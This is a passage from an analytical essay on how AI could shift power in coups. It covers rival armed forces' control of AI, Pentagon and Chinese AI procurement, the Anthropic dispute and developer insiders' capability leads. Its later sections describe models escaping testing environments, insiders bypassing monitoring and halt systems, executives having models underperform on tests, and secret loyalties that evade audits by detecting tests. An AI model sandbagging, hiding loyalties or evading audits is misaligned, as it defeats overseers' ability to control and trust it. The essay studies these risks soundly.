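| Guard as strong as the plotters, unlikely to resist | 0.2 | 50% | 90% |
| Weak guard, likely to resist | 0.8 | 70% | 76% |

With these invented values, making the guard as strong as the plotters lowers the coup's chances of success by 4 points, while making the guard willing to fight lowers them by 18. The real difference might be greater, since plotters who want to avoid a civil war may give up a coup they would probably win once they learn that the guard will fight.

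But the weak correlation with military strength doesn't directly test whether plotters need an advantage, because a country's total strength is a poor guide to which side is stronger at the palace. A plot may draw three battalions from an army of 200,000 or from one of 20,000. A direct test would compare the forces actually available to each side in each coup and count how often the weaker side won. The finding shows that big armies don't make coups succeed, but it leaves open whether plotters need more or better battalions than the guard has.

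The guard commander's coup attempt in the opening case also reverses De Bruin's usual situation, because it comes from the counterweight. This happened in Burkina Faso in September 2015, when the presidential guard detained the interim president and prime minister. Army units marched on the capital, and the interim government was back in office about a week after the coup began. It then disbanded the guard.

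An army may have less to fear from a guard's coup than a guard has from an army's, since every government needs an army but can do without a particular guard. The army's generals could still lose their posts, and its soldiers might dislike taking orders from a small, privileged force. Burkina Faso's army evidently had enough reason to act against the guard. We can't infer from De Bruin's average results how often other armies would do the same.

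### From soldiers to machines

If these findings carry over to AI, the guard's commander has to worry about any force that takes orders from someone else, can reach the palace or its networks, and expects to suffer under the new government. Such a force would be dangerous even if its AI were worse than the commander's. Neither sufficiently capable AI nor a modest advantage over the rival's AI would guarantee the commander success.

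AI should make it much easier for plotters to coordinate, because it could draft plans for several forces at once and help conspirators communicate without meeting. If counterweights worked mainly by keeping commanders apart, AI would undo much of their value. If De Bruin is right that they work mainly by resisting coups, they should still be useful, since being easier to contact doesn't give the guard's officers a reason to trust the plotters.

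Automation threatens resistance more directly. Militia members fight for their pay, their status and perhaps their lives, but a drone has none of these to protect. An automated counterweight will resist only if its commanders order it to or its developers have trained it to. Automation therefore leaves fewer people with something to lose, and fewer whom plotters must buy off. Suppose five officers could each order a counterweight into action, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If software replaces four of them, leaving one officer who can give the order, the chance falls to 30 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so the difference would probably be smaller, but a counterweight could become much less useful against a coup even as its equipment improved.

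A promise to a few people may also be easier to believe than a promise to thousands. A new ruler has little reason to keep an entire militia, but could offer one commander a ministry and money in a foreign account in advance.

It is also unclear how strong a force has to be before it has the "means to resist". A hundred policemen with old rifles can hold a building for a while against better soldiers, and plotters have to decide whether to kill them. Inferior machines may present plotters with neither obstacle. If the guard has found a flaw in the software that all the army's drones share, the army may have no drones to send, however determined its general is. To resist, the army would then need to be closer to parity with the guard, at least in network defence, than the record of human forces suggests. A counterweight that kept some soldiers and radios that don't depend on its AI would be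 less vulnerable to such a flaw.

Because officers are reluctant to fire on fellow soldiers, even a weak human force also has some power to deter plotters. That reluctance would matter less if both sides risked only drones. Plotters might then attack more readily, and a general might resist where a human force would have surrendered, so more coups would probably involve fighting.

Rival forces could also misjudge each other's AI. In her review for The Strategy Bridge, Emily VanMeter wished that De Bruin had said more about incomplete information and people's reasons to misrepresent their strength, which she thought ran through many of the cases. Armed counterweights already make civil war more likely, so the difficulty of judging another force's AI is a reason to worry about rival AI-equipped forces even if they do make coups fail.

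De Bruin's research covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. She has said that it doesn't cover self-coups, where a guard's incentives may reverse. A guard that owes its budget and position to the president has a strong reason to fight a general who wants to replace that president. That dependence also gives it a strong reason to help if the president sends it to close parliament.

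## Whether armies and security services would command separate AI

The contest formulas assume that the guard and the army each have their own AI system. In practice, both might use the same company's model, in the same data centres, under contracts signed by the same minister. A better AI system is of little use to a faction if somebody else can switch it off during a coup.

### What a faction has to control

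Control over an AI system has at least six parts, and a force can have some of them without the others.

The most basic part of an AI system is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If a force only reaches the model over a network, the supplier can end the service within minutes. A force with its own copy is much safer from being cut off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an arrangement close to this between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Once a Claude model was in place on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down, or see what users asked it. The contract limited military use, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits.

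Having a model's weights doesn't guarantee that it will obey, because training affects what it refuses to do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A guard commander using a stolen copy of a commercial model during a coup might face similar refusals.

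The second part is hardware. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes American security agencies as running on AI infrastructure that they don't own. The cloud company, the electricity supplier or whichever soldiers reach the data centre first could cut off a force that rents its computers. If the guard's servers are on an army base, the army controls them regardless of the contract.

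Losing access to updates would weaken a force's position only gradually. A model on the force's own machines doesn't change, so the supplier can't sabotage it remotely, but it also doesn't improve. Anthropic can't update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Withholding the next version would make little difference to a coup that ends within hours, but in a standoff of several months, the force with the older model would fall behind. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon needs to be able to modify and upgrade military AI, and that its strategy for acquiring the necessary legal rights has become conflicted.

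Revoking credentials, the passwords and permissions that let people use a system, is probably the quickest way to cut off access to AI. A network administrator can lock out a whole military command without altering the model, usually on a ministry's orders. Credentials also determine whose orders an automated force accepts, so one person who controlled them could command the entire force.

The fifth part is integration, meaning the model's connections to data, communications and weapons. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American official said that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official couldn't connect the military's AI portal to an inbox or build agents on it. A guard unit with an excellent model but no access to the army's radar or the city's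 cameras would have a similar problem. The agency that owns the data or the contractor that runs the connecting software could cut the unit off.

Armies and security services also need people to keep their AI systems working. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) used contract records to show how closely AI companies' engineers work with the US military. The Army has also appointed executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir to a unit called Detachment 201, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. During a crisis, a company could recall its engineers, or the engineers could refuse to come to work, so they are among the people who could still withhold cooperation after machines have replaced soldiers.

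### Two services with one supplier

Suppose the guard and the army in one country both rent the same model, which runs in the supplier's data centre. In a second country, the guard runs one company's model on servers in its barracks, and the army runs another company's at its headquarters. Each country appears to have two AI-equipped forces.

| Part of control | Who could cut a force off if both rent one model | Who could cut a force off if each runs its own |
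|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier, at once | Nobody, unless they reach the force's own copies |
| Hardware | The data centre's operator | Whoever captures the site or cuts its power |
| Updates | The supplier, for either force or both | Each force's supplier, but the old model still works |
| Credentials | The supplier or the ministry that holds the contract | The force's own administrators |
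| Integration | Owners of the data and connecting software | The same, unless the force has its own |
| Staff | The supplier, which employs them | The force's commanders, if the staff are its own |

In a country that rents AI for both its army and its guard from one supplier, the two forces compete for the supplier's support and may not compete in AI at all. Neither can gain an edge through its own efforts, because any improvement reaches both unless the supplier withholds it from one. If the supplier sides with the guard, the army has no AI. If the supplier cuts off both, the soldiers have to settle any struggle between them without AI.

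An invented example illustrates how much that support could matter. Suppose the two forces are otherwise equal and will fight. There is a 30 per cent chance that the supplier cuts off the army, a 10 per cent chance that it cuts off the guard, and a 60 per cent chance that it serves both. If a force without AI always loses, the guard wins 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 60 per cent of the time. That is slightly better than the 58 per cent that a 10 per cent edge gave at the decisiveness Hwang estimated for Second World War battles. Assuming that a force without AI always loses exaggerates the effect, since the army could still fight with its tanks. Even so, the guard commander might reasonably spend more time winning over the supplier's chief executive than improving the software.

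A supplier that serves both the army and the guard could also expose a plot. If their questions pass through its servers, its employees might notice the guard asking how long the army would take to reach the palace. They could warn the government or sell the information.

When each force in a country runs its own model, their contest in AI is the kind the formulas describe. Even then, one force can undermine the separation by controlling a part that the other needs. Having its own model and servers doesn't help the army much if the guard controls the only network connecting army headquarters to its drones.

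### Shared weaknesses

Many real arrangements fall between these two. Two services might run separate copies of the same model on their own hardware. The supplier can't withdraw either copy, but both have the same flaws, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the other. If the services also run the same accompanying software, they share its faults too.

Suppose two services each have their own AI, and each AI has a one in ten chance of failing on a given night. Both would fail on 1 per cent of nights if the failures were independent, but on 10 per cent if every failure came from a flaw they share. With a shared flaw, a government that treated the second system as an independent backup would underestimate the risk of losing both by a factor of ten.

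Models from different companies can share weaknesses too. The companies may train them on much of the same text, use the same open-source code and run them on the same kind of chip in the same provider's cloud. Shared software also has advantages, because more people test it and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. The repair helps most when there is time to install it.

A failure that stops both sides' AI during a coup helps whichever side can manage without it. In the opening case, that is probably the army, which has more soldiers. It would be different if the guard knew about the flaw beforehand and had prepared to work without the system.

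### Who supplies American forces

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (U.S. Department of War, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*). By then, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general AI portal. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

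The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets rules for the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Its addressees include the director of the FBI and the secretary of homeland security. If a company repeatedly breaks the memorandum's policies, the secretary of war is responsible for ending its contracts for military systems, the director of national intelligence for intelligence systems, and agency heads for other systems. All of these officials answer to the president.

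Two of its provisions directly concern control. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that forces depend on. They must also quickly bring in models from several suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that relying solely on one model had been a mistake.

The services can have several suppliers and still share the same AI. The memorandum also directs agencies to make adapted AI available across the national security bodies where possible, and to set up joint exchanges of data and models. Sharing makes sense for fighting a foreign enemy, but it means that the Army, the Navy and the intelligence agencies may all choose from the same list of AI systems. They could switch if one company stopped supplying them, but a service that the government cut off would have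 to find AI outside this shared pool.

Changing a system's model can also leave the rest of the system unchanged. Palantir's Maven Smart System now uses ChatGPT and Grok instead of Claude, and Michael said some troops preferred the replacements, but the troops still depend on Palantir. The list of eight companies doesn't represent eight independent models, because several of them, such as NVIDIA and Oracle, mainly supply chips or computing.

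### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented conflict between a government and an AI supplier over control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

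Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave bodies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced a ban on military contractors doing any business with the company, and formally designated it a supply-chain risk in early March.

Officials carried out the order quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, told agencies that it was immediately suspending all Anthropic models on its shared platform. Within days, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access and homeland security officials had instructions to block Claude with firewalls. Government administrators, not Anthropic, cut off their colleagues' access on the president's order.

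The classified military systems took much longer. On 10 September, more than six months after the order, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. The Pentagon had chosen a slow transition to avoid hurting itself, and a president who feared a particular command would not be so careful. One security service can also have a model that others are losing, at least for a while. The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April, while the department was removing Claude.

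The lawsuits partly concerned how much control a supplier keeps. Michael had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Michael also said Anthropic had suggested that officials would need to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it.

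On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic had said there was no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

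The two courts' views of the technology are compatible, because a supplier with no power over an operation today may still have a great deal over one next year. The California court's point matters more for a coup, since few coups last long enough for anyone to need a new model.

The California judgment was still in effect when the appeals court ruled, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). But the designation the court upheld keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings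 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Obedience is not loyalty

The documented facts about American military AI concern obedience in general and don't show loyalty to a person or faction. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Such a tool would be as useful to a rebellious colonel with access to it as to the president, so it would remove one obstacle to both coups and self-coups.

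The phrase "all lawful uses" doesn't settle the matter either. During a self-coup, the leader's lawyers will probably say that the orders are lawful, as South Korea's president presumably believed or claimed in 2024. Nguyen notes that the US dispute left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides the limits. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says that relying on accountable commanders works only if the people enforcing the rules respect institutional checks.

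The agencies' quick compliance is also weak evidence of whether the same officials would help to close Congress, because dropping a software supplier on the president's orders is ordinary administration. It does show that a president has the means to cut off an AI supplier. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration had announced an agreement to supply Claude to the legislature and the courts as well as the executive. A parliament that got its AI through an agency under the president might lose it during a coup, when it most needed help.

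Anthropic's refusal is similarly limited evidence about companies. It shows that a supplier may give up valuable contracts rather than remove its restrictions, but not whom any company would support if two generals each claimed to be the lawful commander.

### Who supplies Chinese forces

China's army buys AI from a mixture of state arms firms, research institutes and newer private companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a paper by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, sorts the army's AI contracts by type of supplier. The newer companies won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but eleven of the fifteen largest suppliers were state-owned firms or defence-linked institutes, including the arms maker NORINCO.

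The language models often come from commercial laboratories. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests by China's army for models from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. Many of these models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, which also covers police bodies, reports that defence companies have won contracts to build AI tools for the armed forces. A Reuters review published in the Taipei Times (2025) found that organisations affiliated with the army wanted and used Huawei chips, though Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

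China's army, police and intelligence service all answer to the top leadership of the Communist Party. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the army and the paramilitary People's Armed Police. The Ministry of Public Security runs the ordinary police, and the Ministry of State Security is the main civilian intelligence service. Procurement documents contain far more about the army than about the intelligence service, so it is hard to tell how separate their AI systems are.

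DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so an army command and a police ministry could each download the same model and run it on their own machines. Neither would depend on DeepSeek, which couldn't take the copies back, but both copies would have the same weaknesses. If the two organizations adapted their copies separately, some of those weaknesses might disappear and others would probably remain.

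Chinese companies are also less able to refuse. The Belfer Center notes that Chinese law compels them to cooperate with state security bodies on request, so an open dispute like Anthropic's is hard to imagine. Their legal duty to the state is documented, but we can't infer from it which side a company would obey if the party's leaders split and two security bodies demanded its help at the same time.

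### Why states depend on developers

A government worried about these risks could try to build its own AI. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, explain that this is difficult because states want competent suppliers, but the most competent ones are the hardest to control, and tighter control tends to make them less useful.

Johansen and Kruck distinguish four ways a state can deal with companies. It can work alongside them and pool resources. It can leave them mostly free under voluntary guidelines, which suits rapid technical change. It can build its own capacity so that it no longer needs them, but then it loses their expertise. Or it can keep buying from them under strict rules backed by penalties. They expect strict rules when technology is changing quickly and competition between states is intense. They find that the United States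 has tried all four in turn, because each one leaves policymakers dissatisfied.

The 2026 memorandum appears to take the strict-rules approach, since it relies on binding contract terms and the threat of termination. The Pentagon lost one of the leading developers in its dispute with Anthropic, which shows one drawback of this approach. The loss may have been modest because other developers were ready to take Anthropic's place. It would have been much greater if Anthropic had been far ahead of them.

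A state could conceivably train its own leading model, but a faction such as a palace guard of a few thousand people can't. The guard can rent the best model, though the supplier or the government may cut off access, or it can keep a copy of an older or openly published model that nobody can switch off. If the commander only needs a model that is good enough for the task, the older copy may do. If the plan requires a better model than its rivals have, the guard will probably have to rent one and may lose access when the coup begins.

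### Sudan's second army

In Sudan, a counterweight to the army gained funding that the rest of the state couldn't cut off. President Omar al-Bashir formed the Rapid Support Forces in 2013 out of militias that had fought for the government in Darfur. A 2017 law made them a separate force under the president, and Bashir hoped they would protect him from his own army. Their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, took over gold mines in Darfur and built a family business that exported the gold. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also paid for the force's fighters to serve in Yemen.

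The force didn't save Bashir, because Hemedti joined the army in removing him in April 2019. In October 2021 the two forces together overthrew the civilian-led transitional government. Each had its own money and weapons, but they didn't fight each other at once. They fell out over a plan to merge the Rapid Support Forces into the army, disputing both the timetable and the chain of command, and war began on 15 April 2023.

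A merger would have given the army control of Hemedti's soldiers and their pay, which created the commitment problem that De Bruin describes. The war also shows the danger of trying to bring a well-supplied rival back under central control. The army couldn't stop Hemedti's force by cutting its budget, because much of the force's money came from elsewhere.

Both sides then acquired better drones from abroad, and neither could get the other's supplier to stop. The army used Iranian and Turkish models, which helped it recover ground around the capital. The Rapid Support Forces had no air force at the start, but by May 2025 they could send long-range drones against Port Sudan, the army's wartime seat of government. UN experts described reports that the Emirates were arming the Rapid Support Forces as credible, but the Emirates denied doing so.

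People flew the drones in Sudan or programmed their routes, and most of the fighting involved infantry, artillery and armed pickup trucks, so the war was not a contest in advanced AI. It is evidence about how armed factions are supplied, and applying it to AI is an inference. Foreign backing meant Hemedti did not need money from the Sudanese treasury, but it made him depend on governments with their own interests. A guard that rented its model from a foreign company would be in a similar position, except that the company could end access overnight, while drones already delivered keep flying until they break down or run out of parts.

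## How far developer insiders can get ahead of everyone else

A guard that rents its model from an AI company gets it only after the company's own people have used it for a while, and those people could be plotters. A developer insider is an executive, employee or supervising official with privileged access to an AI company's systems. An insider could have better AI than the army because the company leads its competitors, or because the insider uses models that the company hasn't released.

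An insider's lead over the army also depends on which company's model the army uses. Suppose the leading company is four months ahead of its closest competitor, and both companies release models three months after they start using them internally. An insider at the leading company is three months ahead of an army that rents that company's public model, but seven months ahead of one that rents the competitor's. A government that avoids the leading company because it fears the company's executives could therefore increase those executives' lead over its army.

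### The lead over other companies

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the recent rate, five points equal about four months of progress. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days. Training a leading model takes longer than that, so OpenAI must already have had GPT-6.2 Astra, or something close to it, when Fable 5.2 came out. Public scores therefore depend partly on when companies choose to release their models.

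Google's scores show the same problem. In February 2026, its Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.6 points behind the leader. By early August the gap had grown to almost eight points, mostly because other companies had released stronger models and Google hadn't.

A five-point lead is also close to the smallest the index can detect. Epoch's 90 per cent range for Claude Fable 5, released in June, spans 6.5 points, from 159.3 to 165.8. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than Epoch's later figure.

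The leader also varies by subject. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. A plotter might care most about hacking, where leads can be larger. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #31* relays an Epoch analysis that found Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, seven months ahead of past trends at developing exploits (turning software flaws into working attacks). The model's advantage at finding flaws on a fixed budget was less clear, because its use in Project Glasswing probably came with a large increase in spending. A competitor could match any part of the lead that came from higher spending by increasing its own budget.

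The index doesn't measure ability to seize power, and its points can't be used directly in the contest formulas. It also leaves out unreleased models, which are the ones an insider would use, and Epoch's scores up to the end of July 2026 include no Mythos model.

### How a few months could become a large gap

Ajeya Cotra argues in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the top AI companies' small leads over one another could become very large. Cotra expects people to increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This is manageable while the top companies are within a few months of one another. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company makes far more progress in those few months, so the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in capability.

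Here is an example using the November figures. Suppose the leader is five points ahead when its AI becomes able to do the company's research, and its progress speeds up tenfold, to 140 points a year. The competitor continues at 14 points a year and takes about four months to reach the level at which the leader sped up. By then the leader has gained another 50 points. If both companies then progress at the faster rate, the gap stays at about 50 points.

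Fifty points is roughly the gap between GPT-4, which scored 126 when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5.2. The table applies the same calculation to four companies' best scores as of early August 2026, when Anthropic led with 162.5.

| Company | Best score | Points behind Anthropic | Months behind at 14 points a year | Points behind if progress speeds up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
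| OpenAI | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 8 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 52 |
| Google | 154.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 79 |
| xAI | 153.9 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 86 |

The scores were uncertain enough that the companies could easily have ranked differently. OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level, so an error of two points could have put OpenAI in front. If Cotra's argument is right, chance could play a large part in deciding which company's executives got the huge lead.

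The tenfold figure is an illustration, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to take it seriously. It argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much cognitive work as people, total research effort will start to grow at roughly AI's rate.

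That argument is about technology in general, and according to the paper, progress should speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. This partly applies to AI research, where testing a new idea can require a long training run on costly chips. If progress became only three times faster, the five-point lead would grow to 15 points.

A fast phase could also be short. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* mentions that such an explosion could fizzle and competitors could catch up. If the leader sped up tenfold for only two months, and its competitor later did the same, the gap would peak at about 26 points and return to five after about six months. A temporary lead is less likely to bring permanent dominance, but it could still enable a coup, since a plotter needs the lead only while preparing and carrying out the plot. Two months could be long enough to find flaws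 in an army's network, though probably not to build a factory and fill it with drones.

Competitors might also speed up before they reach the leader's level, for instance by renting the leader's public models to do their own research. This would narrow the gap only if the leader sold its best models instead of keeping them to itself. Cotra would like the law to require leaders to sell them.

At the extreme, Cotra thinks police and armies might have no adequate defence against the leading company's AI except that same AI, so people could be "forced to rely entirely on Claude" for protection from Claude. If the company had trained that AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be working with foreign double agents. Alternatively, the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten even the US military.

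Cotra says there is a good chance, though not a certainty, of this kind of runaway lead if AI research speeds up quickly. The lead would also give the company's insiders much less power if they still needed other people to operate the weapons.

### How insiders get exclusive access

High costs help keep access exclusive by limiting how many companies can compete to build the best AI. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and says data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Once a model exists, serving another customer costs little, so the business has features of a natural monopoly, in which one large supplier can undercut several smaller ones. A government could also merge the country's AI projects to improve security or pool computing power. The merged project might gain a lead of many years, and the officials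 who supervised it would also be insiders.

80,000 Hours suggests that companies may come to rely less on expensive initial training and more on computing power spent while a model works on a problem, which could let more companies compete. But using the best AI would still be expensive. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. An army can afford it more easily than a court or a parliament's research office can, and executives at the company that makes it don't have to pay the public price.

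Delayed release gives insiders a head start even when a company eventually sells everything it makes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet safety standards. Such delays are often sensible, but while they last, people inside the company may have capabilities that outsiders don't. The delays matter more as progress speeds up. A three-month delay amounts to 3.5 points of progress at the recent pace and 35 at ten times that pace.

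Some models never reach the public in full. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic released only Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that block some requests. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8 per cent of its tasks went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 scores almost five points lower on Epoch's index, so on those tasks public users were about four months behind people with the full model. Outsiders couldn't test Mythos 5 independently because it wasn't public.

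AI developers' employees have often had access to models with few safeguards, which Forethought calls "helpful-only" models. These would be much more useful to a plotter than a commercial version, which might refuse to help. Forethought expects companies to give fewer employees access as models become more dangerous. But a chief executive could demand an exemption to save time or reduce legal liability, and a head of state could demand one for national security.

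Automated research removes another reason to share access. Companies have to let many researchers use their best models because those researchers build the next ones. If AI did that work, a few executives could keep the newest model to themselves, and no researchers would see how capable it was. The executives could also instruct the model to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

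The more computing power an insider controls, the more they can do with a model. Suppose a company can run a million copies of its model, and an executive reserves 2 per cent of its computers for a private project. The executive could then run 20,000 copies, and a general with a few hundred licences would struggle to match that, even with the same model. Senior people already influence how companies allocate their computers, so they might gain this advantage without breaking any rule.

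### Whom the companies' rules bind

OpenAI tightened its internal rules after its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, staff use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before OpenAI releases it to the public. Monitors track everything the most capable research models do.

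OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. Output also stops if the system itself fails, so an insider couldn't free a model from control simply by switching the system off. But someone still has to decide to halt a job, and staff might never do so if a chief executive has told them to leave a secret project alone.

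OpenAI designed its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, mainly for models that misbehave and for outsiders who misuse them. The policy does less to restrain OpenAI's own leaders. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the leadership can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The board would therefore be the main obstacle for a chief executive who wanted a dangerous model, whereas an employee would have to persuade the leadership.

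The leadership can also change the rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 and that its new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing. That is a substantial commitment to safety, but it also gives an executive a respectable reason to ask for an unmonitored project when the company is short of computing power.

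The people who enforce the rules also work for the company. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even on OpenAI's account, its leaders had the power to reorganise the team, as executives in most companies would.

The law imposes some duties on developers. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it said that the document showed how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that other internal practices go beyond the law. The company can drop those voluntary practices without breaking these laws. Authorities can also sue, as California did in November, when it took OpenAI to court over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents had escaped from testing environments. But that lawsuit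 came four months after the Hugging Face breach, and a coup may last only hours.

Outside assessors who already work inside the company could notice a problem sooner. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, with procedures for resolving disputes and publishing results. Their careers don't depend on the chief executive, so they may be harder to silence than employees. But they still depend on OpenAI for access, and a plotter would presumably try to hide the relevant model from them.

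OpenAI also thinks developers should have to document safety before continuing any training run of this kind on a leading model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, as an aspiration. A safety case would have to explain who can give the model orders and who could stop them, as well as how the model behaves. If it covered only behaviour, it would miss the danger of a model that works exactly as the developer's chief executive intended.

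### Loyalties that auditors might miss

An AI system has a secret loyalty when it secretly serves someone other than the person or institution it appears to serve. The openly loyal machines in the earlier Korean example would obey the president, and everyone could know it. A secretly loyal system would seem to obey the army's lawful commanders until whoever it secretly served, perhaps an executive at the company that built it, told it to do something else.

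Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use "sophisticated secret loyalties" only for models that work persistently towards someone's goals in many situations, without needing a signal each time. They judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and independence for this, but might acquire them in the near future. Forethought said in 2025 that creating a secret loyalty took so much technical work that it would be hard to do unnoticed at a prominent company. Automated research would remove many of the people who might notice.

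Auditors can test a model's behaviour, but a capable model may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. If an auditor runs 50 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of exposing a secret loyalty, the chance that at least one exposes it is 92 per cent. If the model recognises nearly all the tests, and the chance per test drops to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 5 per cent. Doubling the number of tests would raise it only to about 10 per cent. The auditor needs tests that the model can't recognise, which may be difficult to design if the auditor's own AI is much weaker. In Kastner's story, the rival companies' audit fails for this reason.

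A weaker auditor may also misjudge what it sees. If a model recommends a change to an army's communications, the auditor has to decide whether the advice is good engineering or helps the hidden principal. That is hard if nobody outside the company understands the design. The auditor could ask a stronger AI to check, but the strongest one may come from the company it is auditing.

Examining the model's internal workings and training records might reveal problems that tests miss, but Forethought warns that companies may not give auditors enough access. Audits may also be too slow. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a company could make what is now two and a half years of progress during a three-month audit. By the time the auditors approved the model, the company might be using a much later one they had never seen.

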